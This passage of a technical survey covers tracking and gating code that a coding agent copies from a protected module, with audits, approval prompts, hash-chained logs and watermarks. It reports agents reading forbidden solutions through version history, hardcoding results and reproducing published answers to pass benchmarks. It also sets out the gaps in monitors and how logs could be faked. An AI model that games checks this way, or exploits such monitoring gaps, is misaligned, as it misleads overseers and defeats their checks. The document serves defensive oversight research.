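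Such repeats are common in coding sessions. The agent may open core/pricing.py, see parts of it again in a diff and see more of it in an error report. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids the problem if every copy carries the label, because it removes all the labelled text at once. NeuroTaint's counterfactual check doesn't avoid it, because it removes sources one at a time.

Sightline measures attention instead of removing inputs. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. A model often attends to text without using it, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns accompany real use. It kept an AUC of at least 0.99 when the input appeared three times. At a setting that missed about 1% of real flows, it correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of the inputs that had not influenced the output.

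Sightline needs access to a model's internal calculations, which closed models don't provide. An open model can process a closed model's recorded prompt and output instead, and this worked about as well in tests. Those tests used prompts from ordinary applications, which are very different from a long coding session. Sightline also counts any use of an input, including a decision based on it, so it would correctly report that core/pricing.py had influenced the order form.

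### Rerunning the agent

The most direct counterfactual test is to run the agent again without the read. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the causes of agent failures, shows that changing one step means repeating every later step, because each can depend on the ones before it.

To test the read at step 5, the harness would have to repeat steps 6 to 18. One rerun isn't enough, because an agent given the same history twice may act differently. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) ran Causal Agent Replay with eight reruns for each step it examined. Eight reruns of 13 steps would take 104 steps, more than three times the length of the whole session. The harness would also have to hide the module, or the agent would probably open it again. The harness could offer the interface file instead.

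Reruns can show which parts of a file come from the task. Suppose core/pricing.py rounds each discount separately before adding them up, and utils/price_helpers.py does the same. If code from the reruns also rounds this way, the similarity comes from the task or from how the model usually writes code. If none of it does, and neither the task nor the tests call for this rounding, the agent probably took it from core/pricing.py.

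Eight reruns support only a modest conclusion, because a feature that appears independently in 31% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of appearing in none of them. Ruling out a feature that appears in 5% of runs with the same confidence takes 59 reruns, so rerunning is best kept for a few disputed files.

### Adapting the checks to code

Most files need only a comparison with the protected code the agent had read, not a rerun. The record can narrow this comparison to particular lines. If a search gave the model only ten lines of a module, the file should be compared with those ten lines, and a match with another part of the module needs another explanation.

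The comparison should leave out the public interface, which other files may legitimately repeat. Hu and colleagues traced 40% to 67% of word overlap to the description and tests, with the lowest share for Python rewritten in Python and the highest for Python rewritten in JavaScript. A project can remove everything in the interface file from both sides before calculating a score.

NeuroTaint's four checks also need changes:

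- The harness can add a planted token as a comment when it shows the module to the model. This would catch a careless copy of the whole file, but an agent that takes one function would probably leave the comment behind. The harness must also remove the token if the agent edits the module itself.
- Token runs or winnowing should replace the longest common subsequence, because they require unbroken matches.
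- The embedding model should be one trained on code.
- The chunks should be functions, so that one copied function stands out in a long file.

The threshold can be a reference band, as in Launder-Bench, built from independent implementations of the pricing helpers. If an innocent file is no more likely to get the top score than any of *n* such versions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or 1 in 20 with 19 versions. Sightline uses the same reasoning to limit missed flows. Reruns without the module are a convenient source of versions because they use the same model on the same task. The real false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher, because an agent that has read the module may adopt its naming and style even in files that copy nothing.

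Lineage and content comparison then support each other:

| | Similarity above the band | Similarity within the band |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent had read the module** | Copying is the likeliest explanation | Ordinary use of the interface, or a thorough rewrite |
| **No recorded read** | Coincidence, training data or a gap in the record | No evidence of copying |

For a thorough rewrite, which similarity tools often miss, the influence tests can still show that the module shaped the file.

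### An illustration with the 12 files

TaintBench's rates give a rough idea of how much an influence test could help. They come from a different task, so the following is an illustration and not a forecast. The test has a 93.5% chance of flagging the copy. At a false-alarm rate of 8%, it flags an average of 0.88 of the 11 innocent files. The expected precision is therefore:

`0.935 / (0.935 + 11 × 0.08) ≈ 0.52`

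Precision was 8% with the label alone. A reviewer would now read about two files instead of 12, with a 6.5% chance that the copy wasn't among them. In a longer session with one copy among 40 files, the same rates give a precision of 23%, up from 2.5%.

But the average rate of 8% may be much too low for related code. Suppose only four of the 11 innocent files deal with prices. If the test wrongly flags all four, as NeuroTaint did with every scenario on a shared topic, and flags the other seven at the ordinary rate of 1 in 140, precision falls to 19%. Even a perfect influence test would do little better if those four files use the pricing functions. It would clear the seven unrelated files and correctly flag the other five as influenced by the module, but only one of those five is a copy. To identify the copy, the reviewer has to compare what remains of each file once the interface is removed.

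## Deciding what happens to a flagged write

An influence test might leave a reviewer about two of the 12 files to check. The gate can block each of these files, hold it until a person approves it, let it through with a warning in the record, or have it rewritten by an agent that has never seen core/pricing.py. The best response depends on how likely the file is to be a copy and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

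### The cost of each mistake

A false stop wastes time because the agent has to rewrite a good file or wait for someone to answer. People who get many false alarms also stop reading them. A missed copy causes no problems at first because the code works, but when a developer later changes a discount rule in core/pricing.py, the copy in utils/price_helpers.py still calculates the old price.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged file is a copy, *F* the cost of stopping an innocent file and *M* the cost of missing a copy. Stopping the file is the cheaper choice when

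`p × M > (1 − p) × F`, or `M / F > (1 − p) / p`

The earlier illustration with the 12 files gives three values of *p*:

| Evidence | *p* | Stopping pays if a missed copy costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 8% | 11 false stops |
| Label and influence test, with every pricing-related file flagged | 19% | 4.3 false stops |
| Label and influence test at TaintBench's average rates | 52% | 0.9 false stops |

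The formula treats both mistakes as final, but a gate can make them less harmful. A false stop does little harm if the agent can try again, as does a missed copy if someone finds it before the branch is merged.

### Choosing a response

Blocking needs no human reviewer, so it also works overnight. It suits cases that leave little doubt, such as a new file with the same hash as core/pricing.py. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how to limit the disruption from false blocks. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. When it refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way, so it usually needs only one retry after a false block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. In a sample of 10,000 real calls, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

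The agent needs to know why a write was blocked, because an ordinary refusal from the operating system is only an error code. Zheng and colleagues found that such codes confuse agents, so each ActPlane rule includes an explanation. A rule can also notify the agent without blocking anything. For a copied file, the explanation should point to the permitted alternative, such as calling the functions in core/pricing.py. It shouldn't include the similarity score, because the agent could then keep rewriting the copy until the score fell.

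Holding the file for approval is better when the evidence is inconclusive. A reviewer may know, for example, that the module's owners agreed last week to move one rounding function to utils/. But approval takes up the reviewer's attention, and the agent may have to wait.

A recorded warning barely interrupts the agent's work when it is recorded. It suits a file like the order form, which carries the pricing label but has little in common with the module once the interface is removed. Claude Code's auto mode is even more lenient. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip this check because developers can review them in version control, so a relocated copy in utils/ would pass. That reasoning holds only if somebody reviews the edit, so a project that relies on warnings should require someone to resolve them before the merge.

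The last option is to redo the work in a clean context:

1. The harness removes the flagged file from the workspace, so that the next agent can't read it.
2. It starts a new session in which core/pricing.py is unreadable but its interface file is available.
3. It describes the task using only the user's original request, the interface file and the tests. A description by the first agent would carry the module's label.
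4. The gate compares the new file with the module as before.

If the new file resembles the module as closely as the first version did, the first version may not have been copied. The project can keep the new file either way, so a false stop only adds a second run. A second run won't work for a file that needs the module's internal details. It is also pointless if the rule forbids any second version of the pricing logic, because the agent should then call the module instead.

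### Holding changes in a separate layer

A gate can hold a change only if the change hasn't yet taken effect. Flowsh and Tether make this possible with their temporary layers, an approach called staging. When Flowsh's policy blocks any of a command's changes, Flowsh sends the user one request listing the blocked files.

The user has to approve or deny all of the command's changes together. Kim and colleagues explain why with a command that renames a file and updates its path in a protected settings file. If only the rename took effect, the settings would point to a file that no longer exists. The same could happen in the pricing example if one script writes utils/price_helpers.py and two forms that import it. Discarding only the helpers would break the forms, while discarding all three files would lose two that contain no copied code. The user can deny the request and ask for a new command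 that leaves out the copy, but this relies on the agent to get it right.

Staging can also cover a whole session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues) presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user commits or discards them. One command shows the differences from the original files, and another lists every creation, rename and deletion in order. YoloFS also takes snapshots, and returning to an earlier one doesn't erase what happened afterwards, so a reviewer could still find a verbatim copy that the agent had abandoned.

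With session-long staging, the reviewer gets one set of changes at the end instead of a series of interruptions, but by then the agent may have built several other files on the copy. Holding the file at step 18 avoids this.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents would correct their own mistakes if they could see what their commands had changed. Each of their 11 tasks, set in very small projects, included a routine command that did hidden damage. When shown the list of changed files, Claude Code reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task. A relocated copy would probably look that way too, since the agent wrote it to complete the task.

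Staging can't undo everything. Once the model has read core/pricing.py, the contents stay in its context, so redoing the work requires a new one. Data that has left the machine can't be recalled either. Flowsh checks network requests while a command is running but checks files only when the command ends, so a single command could create the copy, commit it and push it to a remote repository before the file check. To prevent this, the owners could apply the pricing limit to their Git server too, but every push after step 5 would then need approval.

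### A sample approval request

Users often approve commands whose effects they can't see. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80, the user had switched off approvals, chosen to always allow an action or grown tired of the prompts. In 31, the prompt hadn't made the effect clear. Such reports don't measure how common these problems are, but they suggest that an approval prompt should show the change and why it was stopped.

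For utils/price_helpers.py, the request could look like this (the line numbers and comparison results are invented):

```
HELD: new file utils/price_helpers.py (step 18)

Rule         Do not reproduce core/pricing.py outside core/
Reads        Step 5:  model received the whole module (version 9c1e)
             Step 12: tests loaded the module; model received "8 passed"
Comparison   4 of 5 functions match, public interface excluded
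             Most matches in 19 independent versions: 1 of 5
Example      core/pricing.py:42
                 return price - price * rate
             utils/price_helpers.py:7
                 return amount - amount * discount
Used by      No other files yet

[1] Not a copy: apply and clear the pricing label
[2] Permitted copy: apply and keep the pricing label
[3] Discard and redo without access to core/pricing.py
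[4] Discard
```

The request has two forms of approval because each should affect the file's label differently. If the file isn't a copy, it shouldn't keep the label, which would only cause false alarms later. If it is a copy that the owners have decided to permit, it should keep the label so that the gate can still detect copies made from it. Flowsh has only the second form. When a user approves a change, Flowsh applies it and labels the file as usual.

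The request leaves out the agent's account of why it wrote the file, because the agent could persuade a human reviewer to make a bad decision. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its reviewing model's input for the same reason.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports, based on Claude Code usage data, that users approve roughly 93% of permission prompts, a figure Kim and colleagues cite. It adds that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Running the agent in a sandbox, where it needed permission less often, cut the number of prompts by 84%.

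A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and a more direct test of carelessness. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

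The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a project's owners would, and the company was arguing for its automatic check. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to send a reviewer all 12 labelled files. A relocated function is also harder to recognise than a dangerous command because it looks like ordinary code.

People seem to examine larger proposals more closely. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rates don't measure the same kind of care. Still, the difference gives some support for reviewing a session's flagged files together rather than prompting the user about each write.

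### Flowsh's trial

Flowsh reduces the number of approval requests by making them only when the labels show a possible breach. Kim and colleagues tested it on 17 knowledge tasks, such as managing email and sorting bug reports, and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. The agent used GPT-6.2 Sol and attempted each task three times in each of two settings. In one, an ideal approver refused every call that an attack had influenced and approved everything else. In the other, nobody could approve anything.

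The evaluation compared Flowsh with three sandboxes. The lax sandbox allowed everything, but when an approver was present, it requested approval before every shell command. The standard sandbox restricted writes and network access roughly as Claude Code does, and requested approval just as often. The strict sandbox blocked all writes by shell commands and never requested approval.

| | Requests per completed task | Completed with approver | Completed without approver |
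|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge tasks** | | | |
| Lax sandbox | 6.7 | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Standard sandbox | 5.7 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Flowsh | 1.2 | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| **Terminal-Bench** | | | |
| Lax sandbox | 9.7 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 10.0 | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Flowsh | 0.4 | 67.8% | 61.8% |

Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer requests than the lax sandbox on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower. Without an approver, the lax sandbox completed more tasks but stopped none of the attacks, while Flowsh stopped all 40 that reached a model.

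Fewer requests should also make the important ones easier to notice. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request to the approver concerned the attack. But these runs assumed an ideal approver, who never gets tired or makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether data-flow information helps real users or AI reviewers make better decisions.

Flowsh's low request rate on Terminal-Bench depends heavily on the policy, which let commands that had read untrusted data write freely in the task's own directory, apart from a few sensitive files. A copying rule would have to check those ordinary writes. If it relied on the label alone, it would produce 12 requests in one session of the running example.

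### Tether's trial

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two coding-agent benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some sessions contained only the assigned task, and others also contained a harmful one. Tether stopped all 344 harmful sessions within its scope. The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same sessions, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added. The table shows the false-positive rates as false stops per 1,000 benign sessions.

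| Monitor | Harmful sessions stopped | False stops, MonitoringBenchHonest | False stops, LinuxArena | False stops, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 353 | 57 | 97 |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 147 | 17 | 35 |

Tether's figures work out to rates of 2.3%, 5.0% and 4.7%. Of its 74 false stops, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contact with undeclared websites. Sistla and colleagues think Tether applied the policy correctly in these 57 cases, and suggest that it could ask the user instead of refusing. They also refined the policy using sessions from the benchmarks, so a new project will probably have more false stops at first.

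When real violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most stops are false. If one session in 1,000 contained a violation and Tether caught it, Tether would also make about 47 false stops, so only about 2% of its stops would be justified. If one session in 100 contained a violation, that share would rise to 18%.

The perfect detection rate covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether had rules for it. The researchers left out several other kinds:

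- **Background processes.** Tether stops tracing when the foreground command ends.
- **Databases.** Tether has no rules for how information moves through tables and queries.
- **Missing services.** Some sessions needed outside services that the researchers couldn't imitate.
- **Harm that lies only in the content.** An edit to a permitted file can be harmful because of what it says, without breaking any rule about where data may go.

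Tether can block all background processes and database access, which would bring many of the excluded sessions under control but also stop some legitimate work. It can't block all harmful content without also blocking ordinary edits. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of LinuxArena sessions require a person or another model to inspect the content.

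Relocated code is much like that last group. The agent is allowed to write in utils/, but utils/price_helpers.py is a violation because of the code inside it.

### Measuring the rates for copied code

Both trials tested protection against data leaks and damage to files, so their detection, approval and false-stop rates can't be applied to relocated code.

A project can measure its own error rates by running the gate with warnings only for a few weeks while a reviewer checks the flagged files and a random sample of the others. Real copies may be too rare to show how many the gate misses, so the project should also run test sessions in which it tells an agent to relocate the module, sometimes verbatim and sometimes rewritten.

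The results would show which responses are practical. If the gate flags 50 innocent files in 1,000 sessions and each takes three minutes to review, holding them all for review takes two and a half hours of work. If it flags 2,000, the same policy takes 100 hours, and the project would do better to block exact copies, redo the closest matches in a clean context and record warnings for the rest.

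## Using the record after the session

People may not question a new file until months after it passes the gate. A supplier might complain that utils/price_helpers.py resembles its library, or a maintainer might find a second discount function and wonder where it came from. If the project kept the trajectory, an auditor can use it to support a claim that the agent read the original or a claim that it didn't.

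A single entry can prove a read, such as the one at step 5 that put core/pricing.py into the model's context. Ruling out a forbidden read requires a record of everything the model received, because any missing part could contain one.

### Looking for forbidden reads

Much of the evidence on finding forbidden reads comes from coding benchmarks. Benchmark tasks often come from real projects, so a correct solution already exists, and an agent that finds it can pass the tests without solving the task.

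*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited 5,174 runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that removes a feature from a real project and asks the agent to write it again. The runs covered 26 combinations of agent and model. The instructions banned looking up the original code, but the agents had access to the project's version history and an open network connection. A run counted as retrieval if the agent viewed the original code for the feature, or content directly derived from it, by any route. Reading the rest of the project, reading its functional tests or installing its declared dependencies did not count.

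The audit first used a program to scan every tool call for signs of four routes to the protected code: version history, copies on the machine, the internet and the package manager. The program flagged about a quarter of the runs. A language model then read each flagged trajectory, decided whether the agent had actually obtained the code, and cited the steps. It confirmed retrieval in 16% of all runs and in 40% of one model's runs, mostly through version history. About a third of the flagged runs were false positives.

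The true rate may be higher than 16%, because the model read only the runs that the scan had flagged. A project could check for missed cases by reading some of the unflagged runs. If a random sample of 100 contained no retrieval, the rate among all unflagged runs would probably be below 3%.

Wang and colleagues then cleaned the environments for their own set of tasks. They removed the entire commit history, because when they hid only the commits that contained the solution, agents found what they needed in the rest. They also removed build output, cached packages and installed copies of the project. To find unanticipated copies, they regenerated the original version of each affected file and compared it with every file in the environment. They give no retrieval rate for the cleaned environments, so it is unclear how much the cleaning helped. They still excluded runs with signs of cheating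 from the training data they collected in these environments.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods. Each paper and its code were on the same machine, but the agents were not allowed to open them. In early trials, agents that could see the published results often copied them.

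This audit also combined a scan with a model. The scan extracted every file path and web address from the logs and sorted them into allowed and forbidden. Separately, GPT-5.4-mini reviewed the runs for breaches, so it could catch one that the scan missed. It also raised too many alarms. The researchers inspected the serious cases by hand and repeated any run with a confirmed breach. If a log was missing or cut short, the model could classify the run as "insufficient evidence", which kept incomplete logs from passing as clean.

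Kohler and colleagues also checked the finished scripts for results that the agent had typed in as numbers instead of calculating. They found at least some sign of this in 42 of 335 runs. Such a check can find copying that left no trace in the log, because the agent must have got the number from somewhere. A similar sign of copying in utils/price_helpers.py would be an odd discount threshold that also appears in core/pricing.py but not in the task, the interface file or the tests.

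The same study gives a reason to be careful with a model's explanations. The researchers had GPT-5.4 find differences between the original and reproduced analyses and say what caused each one. People checked 53 of these differences and confirmed that 49 were real, but agreed with the stated cause for only 33 of those. On a larger set, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share of differences attributed to the agent from 33% to 45%. Finding a forbidden read is a simpler task, but an auditor should still give more weight to a cited log entry than to a model's account of why the agent wrote something.

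### Attempts and overlap

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, presents a benchmark of 250 tasks in which agents rebuild an application by using a running copy of it. On every platform except the web, the agents aren't supposed to see the application's source code. One audit counted attempts to reach the outside network, open protected files, inspect the installed application or gain extra privileges. It included failed and blocked attempts, so a high count doesn't show that an agent obtained anything.

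A second audit checked the finished code for copied lines. It removed comments and standard boilerplate, matched identical lines, and calculated a score by dividing the number of matches by the number of lines in the original. The median score was between 0.014% and 0.088%, depending on the platform, and the highest was 3.2%.

These percentages understate how much of the new code matches the original, because they are measured against the original's line count. The typical rebuilt application had about 17% as many lines as the original, so it would have scored only about 17% even if the agent had copied every line. At that size, an overlap of 3.2% of the original would be about 19% of the new code. The researchers' reading of the highest-scoring cases is better evidence than the percentages. They found short library calls, declarations and fragments of logic, but no wholesale copying. They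 also acknowledge that exact matching misses renamed and restructured code.

The two audits covered different sets of runs, so they can't show whether agents that made more attempts also produced more overlap. Someone investigating a single file needs evidence of both attempts and overlap from the same run.

### A common procedure

Despite their differences, these audits and several others have much the same steps:

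1. **Define what counts as a forbidden read.** For core/pricing.py, this would include indirect reads, such as a sub-agent's summary, but not the interface file or the tests.
2. **Scan every tool call with broad rules.** False leads cost some reading time, but a later stage may never look at a run that the scan missed.
3. **Review each lead and cite the evidence.** *Feyospace-v1* (2026) gives its reviewing model a single trajectory and no network access. It also tells the model not to follow anything written in the trajectory, because a page or file that the agent read could contain instructions.
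4. **Confirm the result before acting on it.** *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats overlaps and flagged log entries only as leads until one of the researchers has checked the original source. Where evidence is missing, the answer stays "unknown".
5. **Keep attempts apart from successful reads.** In *UserSWE* (2026), reviewers can flag a blocked attempt and still trust the agent's score.

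These steps establish access. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* with HackDetect, which they used to audit 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. HackDetect checks what the benchmark exposed, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent got credit for the result. If an agent opened a hidden file that had no effect on its submission, HackDetect doesn't count the score as misleading. These three checks are similar to checking for access, influence and violation in cases of copied code.

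HackDetect requires each finding to cite particular events, files and lines. A program checks that these exist and rejects the finding if any don't, which guards against a reviewing model inventing evidence. The program doesn't detect whether the model has misinterpreted a real entry.

One of its cases also shows how missing work can be evidence of copying. The task was to find a short, fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts a list, and the best answer was already public. The agent submitted that answer, but its log contained no sign of a search for one, so the reviewing model concluded that the agent had reproduced the published solution. This reasoning is weaker for ordinary code, because a capable model can often write a correct discount function on the first attempt.

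### Clean rooms and the Altai case

Software companies had to show that programmers had not copied code long before there were coding agents. Their usual method is the clean room, which separates the people who study the original from the people who write the new version. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old*, part of a 2002 treatise by Lee Hollaar, describes the procedure:

1. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does.
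2. A lawyer usually checks that the specification contains none of the original's protected expression.
3. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes the new program from the specification.

Companies that made compatible versions of the IBM PC's built-in software worked this way. The separation also protects against unconscious copying. The treatise gives the example of George Harrison. A court found that he had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years before writing "My Sweet Lord".

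Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, described a rewrite that followed part of this procedure. Claude Arney, a programmer, left Computer Associates for Altai and took the source code of a component called ADAPTER with him. He then wrote a similar component, OSCAR, and copied about 30% of its code from ADAPTER. Nobody else at Altai knew about the copying until Computer Associates sued.

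Altai then chose eight programmers who had not worked on the first version of OSCAR to rewrite it. Altai excluded Arney, locked away the ADAPTER code and gave the programmers a description of the operating-system services that the new code had to provide. The rewrite took about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 over the first version, but the courts found that the second did not infringe.

The ruling gives only limited support to clean rooms, because the courts never decided whether the separation had worked. The trial and appeal courts both assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER even during the rewrite. They then asked whether the new code was substantially similar to the old, and Altai won on that comparison.

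### Derivation and infringement

Whether one file derives from another is a technical question about how it was produced, while infringement is a legal question that also depends on ownership, permission and what the law protects. The Altai opinion explains that a plaintiff can prove copying directly, or by showing both access and substantial similarity. A trajectory could be direct evidence of copying if it showed the agent reading a module and then writing out its functions.

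A file can derive from another without infringing its copyright. If one company owns both core/pricing.py and utils/price_helpers.py, copying between them can break the project's rule without infringement. A clean-room specification also carries the original's label, like the descriptions in Launder-Bench, but according to Digital Law Online it does not infringe, because copyright protects a program's expression and not its function. The lawyer's check is therefore a form of declassification.

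The Harrison case shows that infringement doesn't require a recent read, so a log with no forbidden reads can't rule it out. Similarly, a model may reproduce code from its training data without reading anything during the session.

Rewriting also affects the two questions differently. Digital Law Online argues that someone who replaces a program piece by piece may infringe even when none of the original lines remain, because each intermediate version builds on the one before. It notes there was no case law on this point. If the argument is right, an agent that writes out the pricing functions at step 18 and restructures them by step 25 might infringe with the first version, whatever the last one looks like.

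Legally, access also covers more than a recorded read. A later case on vLex, a legal database, quotes the Altai trial court's definition of access as "the opportunity to view or to copy" the work. Under that definition, an agent might have had access to core/pricing.py if it could have opened the file, even if it never did. A company that wants to deny access should therefore record that the agent could not open the file.

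These are American sources from 1992 and 2002, and courts elsewhere, or in a case about an AI agent, could reach different conclusions.

### What would show separation

Suppose that a second agent has rewritten utils/price_helpers.py in a clean context. The record of that session needs an equivalent for each of Altai's precautions:

| What Altai did | What the second agent's record needs |
|---|---|
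| Excluded Arney | Every prompt, message and file that reached the agent, with its origin |
| Locked away the ADAPTER code | A test showing that the agent could not open core/pricing.py, and a search for other copies |
| Chose programmers who had not worked on the first version | A new context, with no memory files or summaries from earlier sessions |
| Supplied a description | The full description, which files it came from, and who wrote and approved it |

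*RECREATIONWORLD* already has a test for the second row. Before a session starts, a program running under the agent's account tries to open the protected files. If it succeeds, the researchers treat the set-up as faulty and don't score the run. The search for other copies could work like AuraForge's, by comparing core/pricing.py with every file in the environment.

Blocking the source files may not hide everything about the original application. In one *RECREATIONWORLD* run, the agent couldn't open the source code, but information about running processes revealed which framework the application used. This small leak isn't evidence of copied code, but an auditor would need the output the agent saw to distinguish the leak from copying.

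The description is the hardest part to check. Kohler and colleagues had one model read each paper and describe its methods, and gave only that description to the agent that wrote the code. They could check the description for leaked results by searching it for numerals. A description of core/pricing.py has no such simple test, because the description could explain every step of the discount algorithm in English. If the second agent needs more than the original request, the interface file and the tests, someone who knows the module should approve the description.

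### The ArtCraft claim

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas announced free, open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop, and described them as "clean-room". According to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening*, Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to make them and called them "super early alpha". ArtCraft, the company behind them, soon offered similar replacements for office and design software.

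Guadamuz (2026) explains in *Recreating Adobe* that the claim means the developers worked from public specifications and from observing Adobe's programs, without copying proprietary code. The image editor, for example, uses Adobe's published specification for Photoshop files. But outsiders didn't know how much of the code Claude had written or whether the process would stand up to scrutiny. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only about two weeks earlier.

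Outsiders can read ArtCraft's code but can't compare it with Adobe's, which is secret. Adobe could make that comparison but, as with chardet, a low similarity score wouldn't prove how the developers had worked.

A complete trajectory could answer some of the open questions about ArtCraft. It would show whether Claude only operated Adobe's programs and read public documents, or also worked from decompiled code, meaning source code that a tool has reconstructed from the finished program. It would also show what Thomas told the agent to do. It couldn't show what Claude remembered from training. When Guadamuz asked about its abilities, Claude replied that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training.

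### Who keeps the log

In the benchmark audits, the researchers ran the agents themselves and had no obvious reason to alter the logs, but in a dispute over copied code, the party that keeps the log usually has an interest in the result. A developer who wants to prove independence could delete the entry for step 5, or write the code with one agent and then stage a clean session with another.

The agent should not be able to change its own log either, so the recorder should run under a different account. The recorder can then link the entries into a hash chain. If eᵢ is the entry for step *i* and H is a hash function, each entry gets a value that also depends on all the entries before it:

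`hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)`

Changing or deleting the entry for step 5 changes h₅ and every later value. A developer who controls the recorder could still recalculate the whole chain, so the project should send the last value to an outside party when the session ends. After that, the developer could not alter the log without the outside party noticing.

A hash chain doesn't show that the log recorded everything. A developer could read the original in an unrecorded session, write notes and paste them into the first prompt of the recorded one, so the auditor has to ask where the starting material came from. Comparing separate records can also reveal gaps. A read that appears in the system-call trace but not in the tool-call log needs an explanation, and so does a bill from the model's provider for more calls than the log contains.

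### Replaying the trajectory

Another way to check a log is to run it again. A trajectory is execution-reproducible if it passes two tests:

- **Edits.** Starting from the commit before the session, the recorded edits produce exactly the files that the project later committed.
- **Commands.** Running the recorded shell commands again in the same directory produces exactly the recorded output, byte for byte.

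The edit test shows whether the log accounts for the final code. If a person had pasted the pricing functions into utils/price_helpers.py after the session, the replayed file would differ from the committed one. The test can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a formatter changing the file through a shell command that the replay left out.

The command test fails more easily. `pytest` normally prints how long the tests took, so its output can differ between runs even without tampering. Network requests, random numbers and changes to installed packages cause the same problem. An auditor should look at what differs before treating a failed command test as a sign of tampering.

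Neither test reliably detects a missing read. Suppose someone deletes step 5, the read of core/pricing.py, from the example log. That read changed no files and none of the remaining commands depended on it, so the remaining edits still produce the committed code and the commands behave as before. The model did depend on the read when it wrote utils/price_helpers.py at step 18, but the replay copies the recorded text instead of having the model write it again. Replay can therefore support the claim that a particular agent wrote a file, but it can't establish that the agent never saw the original.

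### Watermarks in the actions

*TrajMark* deals with logs that people publish in a reduced form, without signatures or hashes. It uses a secret key to hide evidence in the agent's visible actions, and it has two separate parts.

The first part identifies who ran the agent. When the agent is about to read or search a file, the software sometimes substitutes a similar way of reading the same file. The pattern of choices across several trajectories encodes one of 64 labels. In tests with three agent systems and three models, the method recovered the right label from all 27 groups of unaltered trajectories.

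The second part detects tampering. The software adds extra read-only actions, called seals, whose form depends on the actions before them. If someone later changes a protected part of the log, the seals no longer match. The seals caught between 95.5% and 100% of single changes to the parts they cover. In a separate test, the method traced 95.8% of random changes to the right region of the log. The agents solved about as many tasks with the watermarks as without them (26.9% against 26.3%).

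The seals have an important gap for tracking copied code. They cover the number of reads of each type in a segment, but not the names of the files the agent opened while exploring or what it saw in them. Deleting the read at step 5 should therefore raise an alarm, but changing its file name from core/pricing.py to core/tax.py would not, as long as the type of read stayed the same.

The method also requires trusting whoever runs the watermarking software. Anyone with the key can create a valid mark, so a developer who holds it could watermark a false log. *TrajMark* itself recommends cryptographic logs where a trusted recorder can produce them and the people checking can verify them. For protected code, such a log should record the name and contents of every file the agent reads.

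## How lineage is lost and what restores it

A tamper-proof log proves little if the protected code reached the new file by a route that the recorder didn't cover. There are six kinds of gap:

| Gap | Rule that covers it | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background services and databases | Close the channel, or give the whole service one label | Blocked work, or a label on every result | Transfers by programs outside the sandbox |
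| New sessions, memory stores and other agents | Store labels with the data and send them with every message | Labels accumulate | Transfers through places that keep no labels |
| Hosts with both protected and free code | Label each address and check what it returned | The proxy has to read all traffic | Rewritten copies at unknown addresses |
| Choices guided by protected code | Label everything written after the read | Nearly every file gets the label | Little within the session |
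| Summaries and specifications | Label the text and everything written from it | Legitimate rewrites need a person's approval | Details that the approver overlooks |
| Code recalled from training | None that tracks reads; compare all new code with the protected modules | More comparisons and more chance matches | Recalled code in a new form |

The first three gaps are mostly engineering problems. Implicit flow and specifications are harder, because automatic tracking either causes label creep or misses copies. When the agent recalls code from training, the trajectory contains nothing to track.

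### Services and databases

A monitor loses track of code when one command stores it in a database, or passes it to a program that keeps running, and a later command retrieves it. The log then contains a read of core/pricing.py and, some steps later, a database query result, with nothing to connect them.

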